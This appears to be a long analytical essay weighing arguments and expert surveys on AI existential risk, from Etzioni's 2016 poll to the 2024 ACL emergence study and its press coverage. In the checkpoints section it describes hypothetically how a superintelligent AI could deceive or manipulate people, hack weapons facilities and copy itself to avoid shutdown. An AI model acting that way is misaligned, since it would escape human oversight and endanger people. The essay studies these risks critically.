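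The article's claims were more cautious than its title. Etzioni listed the potential risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI, and concluded only that the data did not support predictions that superintelligence would arrive in the foreseeable future. He also told Carmichael (2016), for *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years or more. Etzioni may not have chosen the title, since editors often write headlines, but he did not disown it when critics attacked it.

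### Dafoe and Russell's reply

The critics were Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale. The magazine published their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They started with Bostrom's book, whose argument does not depend on an early date. Bostrom had written that he was not claiming a breakthrough in AI was imminent, and he thought the experts in his surveys gave too little probability to late dates.

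Dafoe and Russell then compared Etzioni's survey with Müller and Bostrom's, which, unlike his, had asked about harm. They reported that more than half of the most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or extremely bad. This is weaker evidence than they made it sound, because it comes from at most 29 people and an outcome can be bad on balance without ending civilisation.

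They also argued that the two sets of dates are consistent. An expert who expected human-level AI in 2040 and superintelligence ten or twenty years later, in line with Müller and Bostrom's results, would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll.

Russell, one of the 80 respondents, had given that answer, so Etzioni's article counted one of the best-known people worried about AI among the experts who do not think it a threat. His case cannot show how many of the other 53 who gave it were worried, but it proves that a researcher could give that answer and still consider AI a threat, contrary to the headline. Etzioni also named Geoffrey Hinton as one of the eminent respondents. Whatever Hinton thought of the danger in 2016, he was warning the public about it by 2023.

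Dafoe and Russell's other arguments vary in strength. They asked whether we should also ignore catastrophic climate change if it is more than 25 years away, which is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a risk because it is distant. Etzioni had complained that gloomy predictions often overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors. They answered that engineers who study reactor meltdowns are not overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity. They also cited Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that an eminent scientist can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

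Etzioni's response appeared below theirs on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that scientists should avoid personal attacks and judge claims about AI risk on data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said that his article had offered "unique data", and that time would tell about the remaining differences. He did not answer the criticism of his main claim or explain how a question about dates could support a headline about danger, or whether Russell belonged in the 92.5%. AI Impacts lists the article under a milder title, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", but Etzioni had not asked the Fellows how much of a threat they thought AI was.

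### What a referee would have asked for

A referee would almost certainly have demanded a different title or a second question. The category "more than 25 years" also needed splitting, since it covers both 2042 and the year 3000. One Fellow commented that superintelligence would most likely take centuries, "But not never", but respondents could not distinguish centuries from decades on the form. Combining the 54 who chose "more than 25 years" with the 20 who chose "never" hides a larger disagreement, between people who expect superintelligence and people who rule it out. Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of the experts expect it.

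Reviewers would also have asked about the 113 Fellows who did not reply. Those who said "never" were a quarter of the respondents but only about a tenth of the people Etzioni asked, and he gave no evidence that the non-respondents thought the same way.

With those changes, Etzioni would have shown that few of the senior AI researchers who replied expected superintelligence by 2041, a modest but useful result. He acknowledged that surveys have "limited scientific value" because their results depend on the wording and the choice of respondents.

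### A survey that passed peer review

In 2016 Dafoe was also working with Katja Grace of AI Impacts on a larger survey, which asked researchers about harm as well as dates. Grace has repeated it several times, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2022 and 2023 rounds in October 2025. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 round, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 2,778 (15%) took part.

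Every respondent was asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each respondent also got a more direct question, chosen at random from a set of three.

| Outcome to estimate | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
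| Extremely bad (for example human extinction), if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

These answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that few experts see a threat, and with each other. If AI destroys humanity because people cannot control it, then advances in AI have destroyed humanity, so the probability in the third row cannot be higher than the one in the second. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave a median twice as high. People like round numbers, so a small difference in opinion could move the median from 5% to 10%, but the difference is still in the wrong direction. The dates have a similar problem. Respondents gave a 50% chance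 that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every job only by 2116.

Sceptics can find support in the same survey. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Respondents also considered eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and taking actions to gain power was the only one they thought less likely than not. But 54% gave Russell's argument that advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for, not what you want, one of the top two importance ratings.

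### The critics of that survey

When the results first appeared as a preprint in January 2024, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* included objections from researchers, two of whom had refused or ignored the invitation to take the survey.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that some of them required people to assume that machines will surpass humans at everything, so almost any result could sound alarming. But only the question in the first row of the table includes this assumption. A larger share of people gave at least 10% on each of the three direct questions, which do not include it.

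Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey never specified how extinction would happen. He has a point, because the published version doesn't specify this either. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior people are more likely to answer such emails, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the estimate in the first row. Other critics pointed to the survey's funders, some of whom belong to effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as a possible threat to human survival.

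Grace answered critics at length in *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so that number did not come from people with a strong interest in the subject. This check does not account for sceptics who declined to take part, as Dietterich did, though Grace thinks there were few of them. She also replied that funding for such surveys was easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone. Readers have to take her word for that, but the questions and the anonymised answers are public.

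Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the danger was zero, the 38% in the first row would still be about 1,000 published AI researchers, or 5% of everyone Grace and colleagues contacted. The survey is therefore strong evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but the low response rate makes it weaker evidence that more than a third do.

### Familiarity with the safety literature

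To find out why experts differ so much on AI risk, Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. A writer could cite the survey in support of either side, although at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

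Field also asked how well respondents knew the ideas behind concerns about catastrophic risk. For instrumental convergence, 21% knew the concept at least fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less inclined to think others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

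Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Alternatively, people who are already worried may read more about safety. Safety researchers, who know the terms and tend to worry, made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a fellowship programme that Field attended. Field's own experiment gives the unfamiliarity explanation little support, because respondents barely changed their minds after reading a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology. The passage may have been too short to test the idea. But unfamiliarity cannot explain the scepticism of LeCun, who said he understood instrumental convergence and rejected it.

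### The 3% who put extinction first

Ten years after Etzioni's poll, a larger survey repeated its mistake. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed replies from 4,260 researchers, collected in the summer of 2024. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% of those who answered named existential risk. Karanam used the same data in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered, "Our survey suggests not."

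A question about people's greatest worry cannot show that. Only 11% gave the most common answer, malicious use, but that doesn't mean the other 89% are relaxed about it. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation, which is already a problem, as their greatest worry. The team counted worries about alignment and control separately, at another 4%. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure is incomplete.

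The survey does support the claim that very few researchers rank extinction as their top concern. This helps people who say that public debate gives extinction too much attention, though they would still need to show that researchers' priorities are right.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Grace's survey for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and Grace criticises theirs for a low response rate. They invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 4,260 gave usable answers. Grace puts the response rate at 4%, which counts only usable answers, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Both figures are correct, and the higher one is about half the response rate of Grace's survey.

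### What polls can settle

Who is polled matters at least as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an audience at Harvard's answers to a version of Grace's question about extinction or disempowerment. Their average estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among Grace's researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the wording and date also differed.

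Polls can refute false claims about what experts believe, such as that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously, or that the field agrees it is coming. Grace says a main reason for her survey was that people often assumed no AI researcher was worried, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it were true.

But a poll of researchers measures their opinions, not the danger. Weather forecasters learn over the years how far to trust their estimates because they find out the next day whether they were right. Nobody has had that kind of practice with human extinction. So even a median of 0.1% would not have justified a dismissal, and campaigners who quote the median of 5% as the chance of extinction are also reading too much into a survey.

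Peer review does not remove this limit. Referees could examine how Grace and colleagues chose their sample and analysed the answers, but not the reasoning behind thousands of estimates, because respondents did not have to defend them. Some structured forecasting exercises ask participants for their reasons. Testing a dismissal also requires critics to check its argument step by step, and Etzioni's poll could not have provided that check even with a perfect sample.

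## Press arguments rebuilt and tested in academic journals

Critics can check an argument step by step only if someone has written out the steps, which opinion writers seldom do. In the refereed journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, Swoboda and colleagues rewrote each of three press arguments as numbered premises and a conclusion, then looked for weak points. Two of their sources, a magazine essay and a *Nature* editorial, were published within a month of each other in 2023.

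### The Noema essay and the Nature editorial

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Seven weeks later, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction by a rogue superintelligence was "extremely unlikely" and did not deserve that priority. Richards and two of his co-authors research AI at universities in Montreal, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

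The essay's main argument comes from biology. One species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and the essay argues that AI does none of these. AI has no body to hunt with, people decide how much energy it uses, and it relies on people for its power, chips and cables. A superintelligence would "presumably" notice this reliance and try to preserve humanity, as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. According to the essay, AI could do without people only if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories. That is a long way off, and people could step in at many points before then, which the essay calls checkpoints.

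Richards and colleagues dispute only that extinction by superintelligence belongs among the world's top priorities. They want research on existential risk to continue, and they accept that flawed AI could kill millions, for example through an automated nuclear weapons system.

A referee would have asked for an estimate of how likely "extremely unlikely" means, because the rest of the case depends on it. The essay compares worrying about rogue AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinitely bad hell is reason enough to believe in God. But Bengio's 99.9% was alarming without assuming an infinite harm. The essay also points out that society spends little on stopping asteroids because a large strike is improbable. Astronomers estimated that probability by dating craters and tracking asteroids, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent machines.

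Noema describes itself as a magazine of longform journalism and mentions no referees, so the essay had an editor's check at most.

*Nature*, which scientists know for its refereed research, ran an editorial in late June 2023 titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's complaint about "fearmongering narratives" and its comparison of the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. The editorial also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

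Referees probably saw none of this. According to Nature's *Other submitted material*, a guide for authors archived in 2009, the journal's editors write or commission its editorials, and readers' letters about them do not usually go through peer review either. The editorials are also unsigned. The Scientist's *Editorials* reported that *Nature* kept this practice while other major journals were abandoning it. Readers therefore could not tell who had judged the warnings fearmongering, or what that person knew about AI. In a bibliography, the editorial has a volume and page numbers, as a research paper does.

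The first detailed reply came from Huw Price, former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly, who was then running it. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), they called the editorial irresponsible and urged *Nature* to reconsider. Ten months later, Price made the case in *Royal Society Open Science*, a peer-reviewed journal.

His principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before you can ignore it. Airlines have about one serious accident in ten million flights, and he suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. Even at that level, the expected number of deaths would be 800. He argues that *Nature* cannot have had the expertise to show that the danger from AI is below this limit, though he doesn't claim that it is above. As a warning, he cites the space shuttle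 *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers thought the real figure was about one in 100.

Price also considers the objection that his principle would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That answer is weaker than it sounds, because many of those probabilities are opinions like those Grace's survey collected. But his point about the burden of proof still holds, because someone who says "we don't know" needs much less evidence than someone who tells the public to stop talking about the risk.

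### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues draw what they call the Distraction Argument from sources including the editorial, Gebru's remarks and a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI is causing today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is sound if both are true.

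| Claimed effect of the talk | Swoboda and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | They are prominent because they have money and power; tobacco and energy executives typically played risks down |
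| AI companies steer public debate towards future risks | Little evidence; Google's chief executive, for one, reacted strongly to complaints about biased images |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They also reject the second premise, because attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to another and may even increase interest in both. They concede that some distraction could occur. For instance, removing bias from training data helps with present harms but may do nothing about existential risk.

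Their evidence is only slightly better than the editorial's. It consists mostly of individual episodes, plus a blog post by Erich Grunewald, who looked at search trends and the funding of AI ethics organisations. The episodes can also be read differently. The governor's veto shows that he put present harms first, but California's legislators had already spent months on the bill, which is the kind of lost time the argument is about.

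A defender would do best to drop the claims about hype and motives and keep only the claim that attention is scarce, since governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics cannot study everything. Richards and colleagues make this case in Noema. They give the example of limits on releasing AI models openly, which might help to prevent an uncontrollable AI but could also make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues cite the Noema essay only for its discussion of checkpoints, so they reply only briefly to the scarcity argument. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, argued similarly to Richards and colleagues in a 2025 position paper. It takes long-term risks seriously and objects only when AGI gets "outsized attention".

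The distraction argument also makes a prediction that social scientists can test.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this argument. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third were American, and the second was split evenly between Americans and Britons. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a result they like.

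Three groups of participants each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ only in content. The participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

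People who had just read about extinction mostly did not care less about immediate harms, contrary to the distraction hypothesis. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the second increase could easily be chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third experiment, every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

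In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where the rating rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points. It was probably noise, but the study's title still states the finding a little more firmly than the results support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

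The experiment is good evidence of what members of the public think shortly after reading a few headlines, but years of such headlines might have a different effect. More importantly, a participant can rate two dangers highly, whereas a minister with time for one bill, or a foundation with one grant to give, has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure what funders paid for or which laws passed. Someone could study this using budgets and legislative calendars, but the release of ChatGPT would complicate the analysis because it made people more interested in every kind of AI risk at once.

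### The argument from human frailty

Several experts quoted in the press hold that the real danger is people. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Others pointed to careless design, bad decisions and malicious use, none of which requires a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues put the argument like this:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part. Frailty covers ignorance, bias, recklessness and selfishness, in organisations as well as individuals.
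2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore they can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are other good reasons to reduce those frailties.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about AGI, superintelligence or AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to do so.

They accept premise 4 and think premise 5 fails. To reduce the frailties that matter, you have to know which ones they are, and that may require studying takeover scenarios. A defender would also have to explain why society cannot do both. Human error contributes to most car crashes, and better driver training is worth having for many reasons, but that doesn't mean engineers should stop designing seat belts.

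Premise 1 is plausible for some disasters and less so for others. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work independently and do nothing foolish, but whose results become dangerous when combined. You could reply that failing to coordinate is a frailty too. They accept that this reply has merit, but point out that if every conceivable cause of a disaster counts as human frailty, the premise is true by definition and gives no guidance about what to fix.

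They give Premise 2 less attention at first, but later question whether people can overcome their limits far enough. Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which is a concern if safety depends on expert judgement. They add that humanity may get only one chance with a superintelligence, unlike with most technologies.

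A defender's best reply is that it makes sense to fund audits, incident reports and careful engineering first, because they help against ordinary accidents and might help against a takeover. Researchers could then study exotic scenarios where those measures leave gaps. That is a sensible way to budget, but someone still has to look for the gaps, and until they have, the defender can't claim that takeover scenarios need few resources.

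This argument also conflicts with LeCun's, though a reader might find both reassuring. LeCun is confident that nobody would be stupid enough to build a superintelligence without safeguards, while Sharkey and the others expect people to be stupid and consider that the main thing to worry about.

### The checkpoints argument

Steven Pinker, a psychologist, gave the shortest version of the last argument in his book *Enlightenment Now*. The way to deal with a malevolent and tamperproof Doomsday Computer, he wrote, is "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks with the Noema essay:

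1. A superintelligent AI would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity.
2. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy and give it access to weapons of mass destruction. They would also have to fail to switch it off.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that humans can prevent existential threats from superintelligence by making appropriate decisions, which is a much weaker claim than "the risk is negligible". People can prevent most wars the same way, and wars still happen. Swoboda and colleagues note that people who fear extinction accept much of the argument. For example, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause for six months was an attempt to use a checkpoint.

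They therefore accept that checkpoints exist but doubt that the ones on the list would work. They are most sceptical of those that come after somebody has built the superintelligence. Such a system could make money on the financial markets, persuade or deceive people, and hack into weapons facilities. It could also store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off.

Some of this is true by definition, since anything called a superintelligence would be better than people at escaping. But even with a fortune made on the stock market, the AI would still need people to run chip factories, as Richards and colleagues said. That need would give it a reason to keep people alive until robots could do the work, but it wouldn't give people control.

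Richards and colleagues also foresaw that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs. They proposed teaching the public about AI and developing software against manipulation, as companies do against phishing emails. After years of such measures, employees still click on links in phishing emails written by humans, and a superintelligent AI could be more persuasive.

Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the decision whether to build the system at all. That safeguard works only if people can recognise a dangerous AI in advance and agree not to build it. Models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and the tools for inspecting them sometimes produce plausible but wrong explanations. Agreement is also doubtful, because no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in a 2023 letter. Swoboda and colleagues infer that laboratories would be even less likely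 to hold back when more money is at stake. A defender could fairly reply that one rejected letter with no legal force is weak evidence of what governments would do after a serious accident.

A defender's best answer is to rely on checkpoints that anyone can see. People can notice a power station without understanding neural networks, and a fully automated supply chain would take years to build. Richards and colleagues call their checkpoints red flags for this reason. But they do not say how much automation would count as a red flag or who would act on it, so a critic cannot tell whether people have already passed one.

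The risk also depends on whether the checkpoints would fail separately or together. Suppose, for illustration, that people miss each of the five one time in ten. If the misses are unrelated, all five fail once in 100,000 cases, which is reassuring but still a hundred times worse than Price's airline standard. Now suppose that in one case out of twenty, competition between companies or countries is so fierce that people let the AI through every checkpoint. The overall failure rate is then at least 5%, and adding more checkpoints of the same kind would hardly lower it. Neither the Noema essay nor the paper examines which case is closer to the truth.

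### Whether the original authors answered

Swoboda and colleagues say they do not attribute the premises or conclusions to anyone they quote. They cared more about building a plausible version of each line of thought than about what a particular author meant. This lets readers attack a numbered premise without attacking a person, but it also means that nobody has to defend the result. The checkpoints argument combines a psychologist's one-line remedy, an executive's question and a long essay by four researchers, and perhaps none of these people would accept all of it. Richards could agree with the entire refutation and still keep his own position, which was about priorities.

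Whoever rebuilds an argument also chooses which version to test. The paper uses the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute, where co-author Risto Uuk works, both as an example of a checkpoint and as evidence that laboratories won't cooperate. His affiliation is on the first page, and readers can check the reasoning without trusting him. Still, Agüera y Arcas's job at Google is at least as relevant to the Noema essay as Uuk's job is to the paper, and no opponent approved the wording of the argument in either case.

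None of the people whose remarks went into the three arguments seems to have published a reply to the paper, and *Nature* does not seem to have answered Price. Schmidt did change his mind, but well before the paper was published. By May 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use. In a September 2023 interview, also before the paper, Richards said he would have supported the extinction statement if it had merely called the danger something researchers need to consider. This is much closer to his critics' position than the word "illusion" in the essay's title suggests.

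Other defenders of the distraction argument, Jecker and colleagues, published it in a journal themselves, as *AI and the falling sky* in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2024. They argue that existential risk grabs headlines and diverts attention from immediate threats, including the unfair distribution of AI's risks and benefits, and that technology leaders who dominate the debate have conflicts of interest. The journal printed commentaries, and Jecker and colleagues responded in the same issue with *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024). At least one commentary, *A Sleight of Hand* (2024), praised their analysis and accused longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, of a "nifty trick" in letting uncertain benefits for future people outweigh concrete harms to people alive now.

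A hostile commentator would have tested the argument by Jecker and colleagues harder, but they did publish their own premises under their names and answer comments on them in print. Swoboda and colleagues could not make anyone do the same. Their paper ends by inviting academics to challenge or refine the three arguments it examines.

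## A 2024 conference paper announced as showing no existential threat

In 2024 a team of language-model researchers dismissed catastrophic AI risk alongside peer-reviewed experiments, which the press arguments had lacked. Iryna Gurevych of TU Darmstadt in Germany and Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath led the study. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published it that August at its annual conference, a leading refereed venue for language-processing research. The team investigated where the surprising abilities of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come from. The University of Bath (2024) announced that LLMs cannot learn by themselves or pick up new skills, and therefore "pose no existential threat to humanity".

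### Emergent abilities and in-context learning

According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the word "emergence" comes from the study of complex systems, where it describes a whole that you cannot explain just by looking at its parts. Language-model researchers use it more narrowly, for an ability that small models lack and larger ones have. On a graph of test scores against model size, the line stays at the level of guessing and then jumps.

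The jumps in ability alarm people because nobody predicts them. If a larger model can suddenly do arithmetic, a still larger one might suddenly be able to plan or deceive, and its makers would find out only after building it.

In-context learning is the ability to do a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, illustrate it with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". An LLM answers 12 because both examples add an extra one to the sum. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, do not change (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), so what it learns from the examples lasts only as long as the prompt.

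### What the team tested

In their public summary, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues reason that a model that can solve a problem only with help has not shown much independent ability, just as a student who first needs to see three similar problems worked through has not. Earlier researchers had often put examples in the prompt or tested models after instruction tuning, which is extra training on instructions paired with good answers. Either kind of help could make an ability seem to come from size alone.

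According to a discussion of the September 2023 preprint, the team tested 18 models, ranging from 60 million to 175 billion parameters, on 22 tasks in more than 1,000 experiments. Earlier work had found emergence on 14 of those tasks, but only 2 of the 14 still showed it once the team accounted for the help.

Lu and colleagues still had to explain why instruction-tuned models do so well without examples. They propose that such a model turns an instruction into something like a set of examples and then uses in-context learning on those. Asked for 920214 × 2939, it would behave as if the prompt had contained several other multiplications with their answers. They do not claim that the model literally does this, and they leave the mechanism to later research.

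The paper tested whether two very different models both rely on in-context learning. It compared FlanT5, which was instruction-tuned and given no examples, with a GPT model that was not instruction-tuned but was given examples. If both rely on in-context learning, they should succeed at many of the same tasks, and they did.

That is some evidence for the theory, but the models could also overlap because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose each model can do 11 of the 22 tasks. If their successes were unrelated, you would expect them to share five or six. If each did the 11 easiest, they would share all 11, regardless of how they worked internally. The summary does not explain how the team ruled this out.

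Lu and colleagues also argue that a model with real reasoning abilities would not invent facts, need carefully worded prompts or reach correct answers through contradictory steps. People can reason, yet they misremember things, misread badly worded questions and sometimes get the right answer for the wrong reason.

Researchers also dispute whether in-context learning is itself emergent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) counts it among the abilities that appeared as models grew. One of the 2024 paper's authors replied to a similar point that it improves predictably with size. But Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues accept that its growing power eventually reaches a critical point at which a model can solve a particular task. So even if in-context learning improves predictably, we can't tell from that which tasks will become possible next year.

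### The steps from the finding to the conclusion

The finding about in-context learning is useful whether or not AI is dangerous. Concluding from it that AI poses "no existential threat" requires several more premises, which the researchers and Bath mostly left unstated.

| Step | Did the experiments test it? |
|---|---|
| 1. In-context learning, memory and knowledge of language explain most abilities that seemed to emerge | Yes, for 18 models and 22 tasks |
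| 2. These models therefore have no emergent reasoning abilities | Partly; the team found none without examples or tuning, but whether reasoning from a prompt counts is a matter of definition |
| 3. The same is true of other models, including larger and later ones | No |
| 4. If an ability depends on the prompt, users can predict and control it | No |
| 5. An LLM could threaten humanity's existence only through abilities that nobody predicted or asked for | No |

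If all five are true, LLMs pose no existential threat.

Step 3 was already a guess about the best model of the time. The team could not test the untuned version of GPT-4 because OpenAI had not released it. Lu and colleagues expected their findings to hold for it because it also invented facts and contradicted itself. According to *Study*, a report by the German technology site heise, they assumed the same of every model that hallucinates or needs prompt engineering. Unlike some other researchers, they did not offer a proof that machines can never reason, so a better model could overturn this step.

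The best support for step 4 comes from earlier experiments in which researchers swapped the labels on the examples in their prompts, so that "positive" meant a bad film review. Large models followed the new labels. This shows that a prompt can strongly steer a model, but it doesn't rule out other influences. The prompt may also not come from the user. An AI agent, an LLM that uses software to work through a task, reads web pages and its own earlier output as it works, and these become part of its prompt.

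The last step is the weakest because it leaves out people who want to do harm. When Urbina and colleagues repurposed an AI to design chemical weapons, it did what they asked. A company could also deliberately train a model to plan and pursue goals, in which case the ability would not be unexpected.

Lu and colleagues, not Bath's press office, made the leap from step 1 to the conclusion. They wrote that, because they had shown a lack of emergent reasoning, these models can be deployed without concern about "the prospect of an existential threat". The preprint's abstract had made a similar claim about easing safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell whether any referee objected to the claim. The British government cited the study in a discussion paper for its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, months before the conference accepted it.

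### Two universities announce the same study

Bath's press office broadened some of the claims. Lu and colleagues said the absence of an existential threat "does not mean there are no safety concerns". The press office wrote that companies can keep deploying LLMs "without safety concerns", though people can still misuse them, and called the models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". Lu and colleagues thought that merely making models bigger was unlikely to produce emergent reasoning, while the press office wrote that LLMs were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew. It also described the more than 1,000 experiments reported for the preprint as "thousands".

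Tayyar Madabushi's quotes in the announcement were nearly as strong. He said the study showed that it was "not valid" to fear a model doing something completely unexpected and dangerous, and that it would be premature to regulate AI because of perceived existential threats. The second claim is about policy and requires estimates of the danger and of the consequences of waiting, neither of which the experiments measured.

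Gurevych was more careful, saying that "our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". She said only that the evidence did not support the supposed emergence of complex thinking skills associated with specific threats. That finding does not rule out a future threat. She still partly agreed with her colleague about priorities, as she thought researchers should concentrate on other risks, such as fake news.

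Both universities printed Gurevych's statement, Bath at the end of its release. Her own university, TU Darmstadt, led with a less sweeping claim, under the title *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (TU Darmstadt, 2024). Only Bath told readers that LLMs pose no existential threat. Some of the press picked up Gurevych's caution. TU Darmstadt later listed coverage that included a *Frankfurter Rundschau* headline describing ChatGPT and similar systems as dumber than expected but still a threat.

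The referees judged only the paper. Bath wrote the announcement after they had finished. But Bath said in its second sentence that the study was appearing at "the premier international conference" in its field, so a reader could easily assume that experts had also approved the first sentence.

### An objection from a forum

A commenter on an online forum had already objected to the preprint, arguing that people should worry more if the study was right. Bath's announcement does not address this objection. The commenter wrote that until 2020 many researchers had thought a machine could not learn a task from a few examples the way LLMs now did. If most of the surprising abilities came from this one skill, clever prompting might get far more out of existing models without much extra training, and very capable AI would be closer than people thought.

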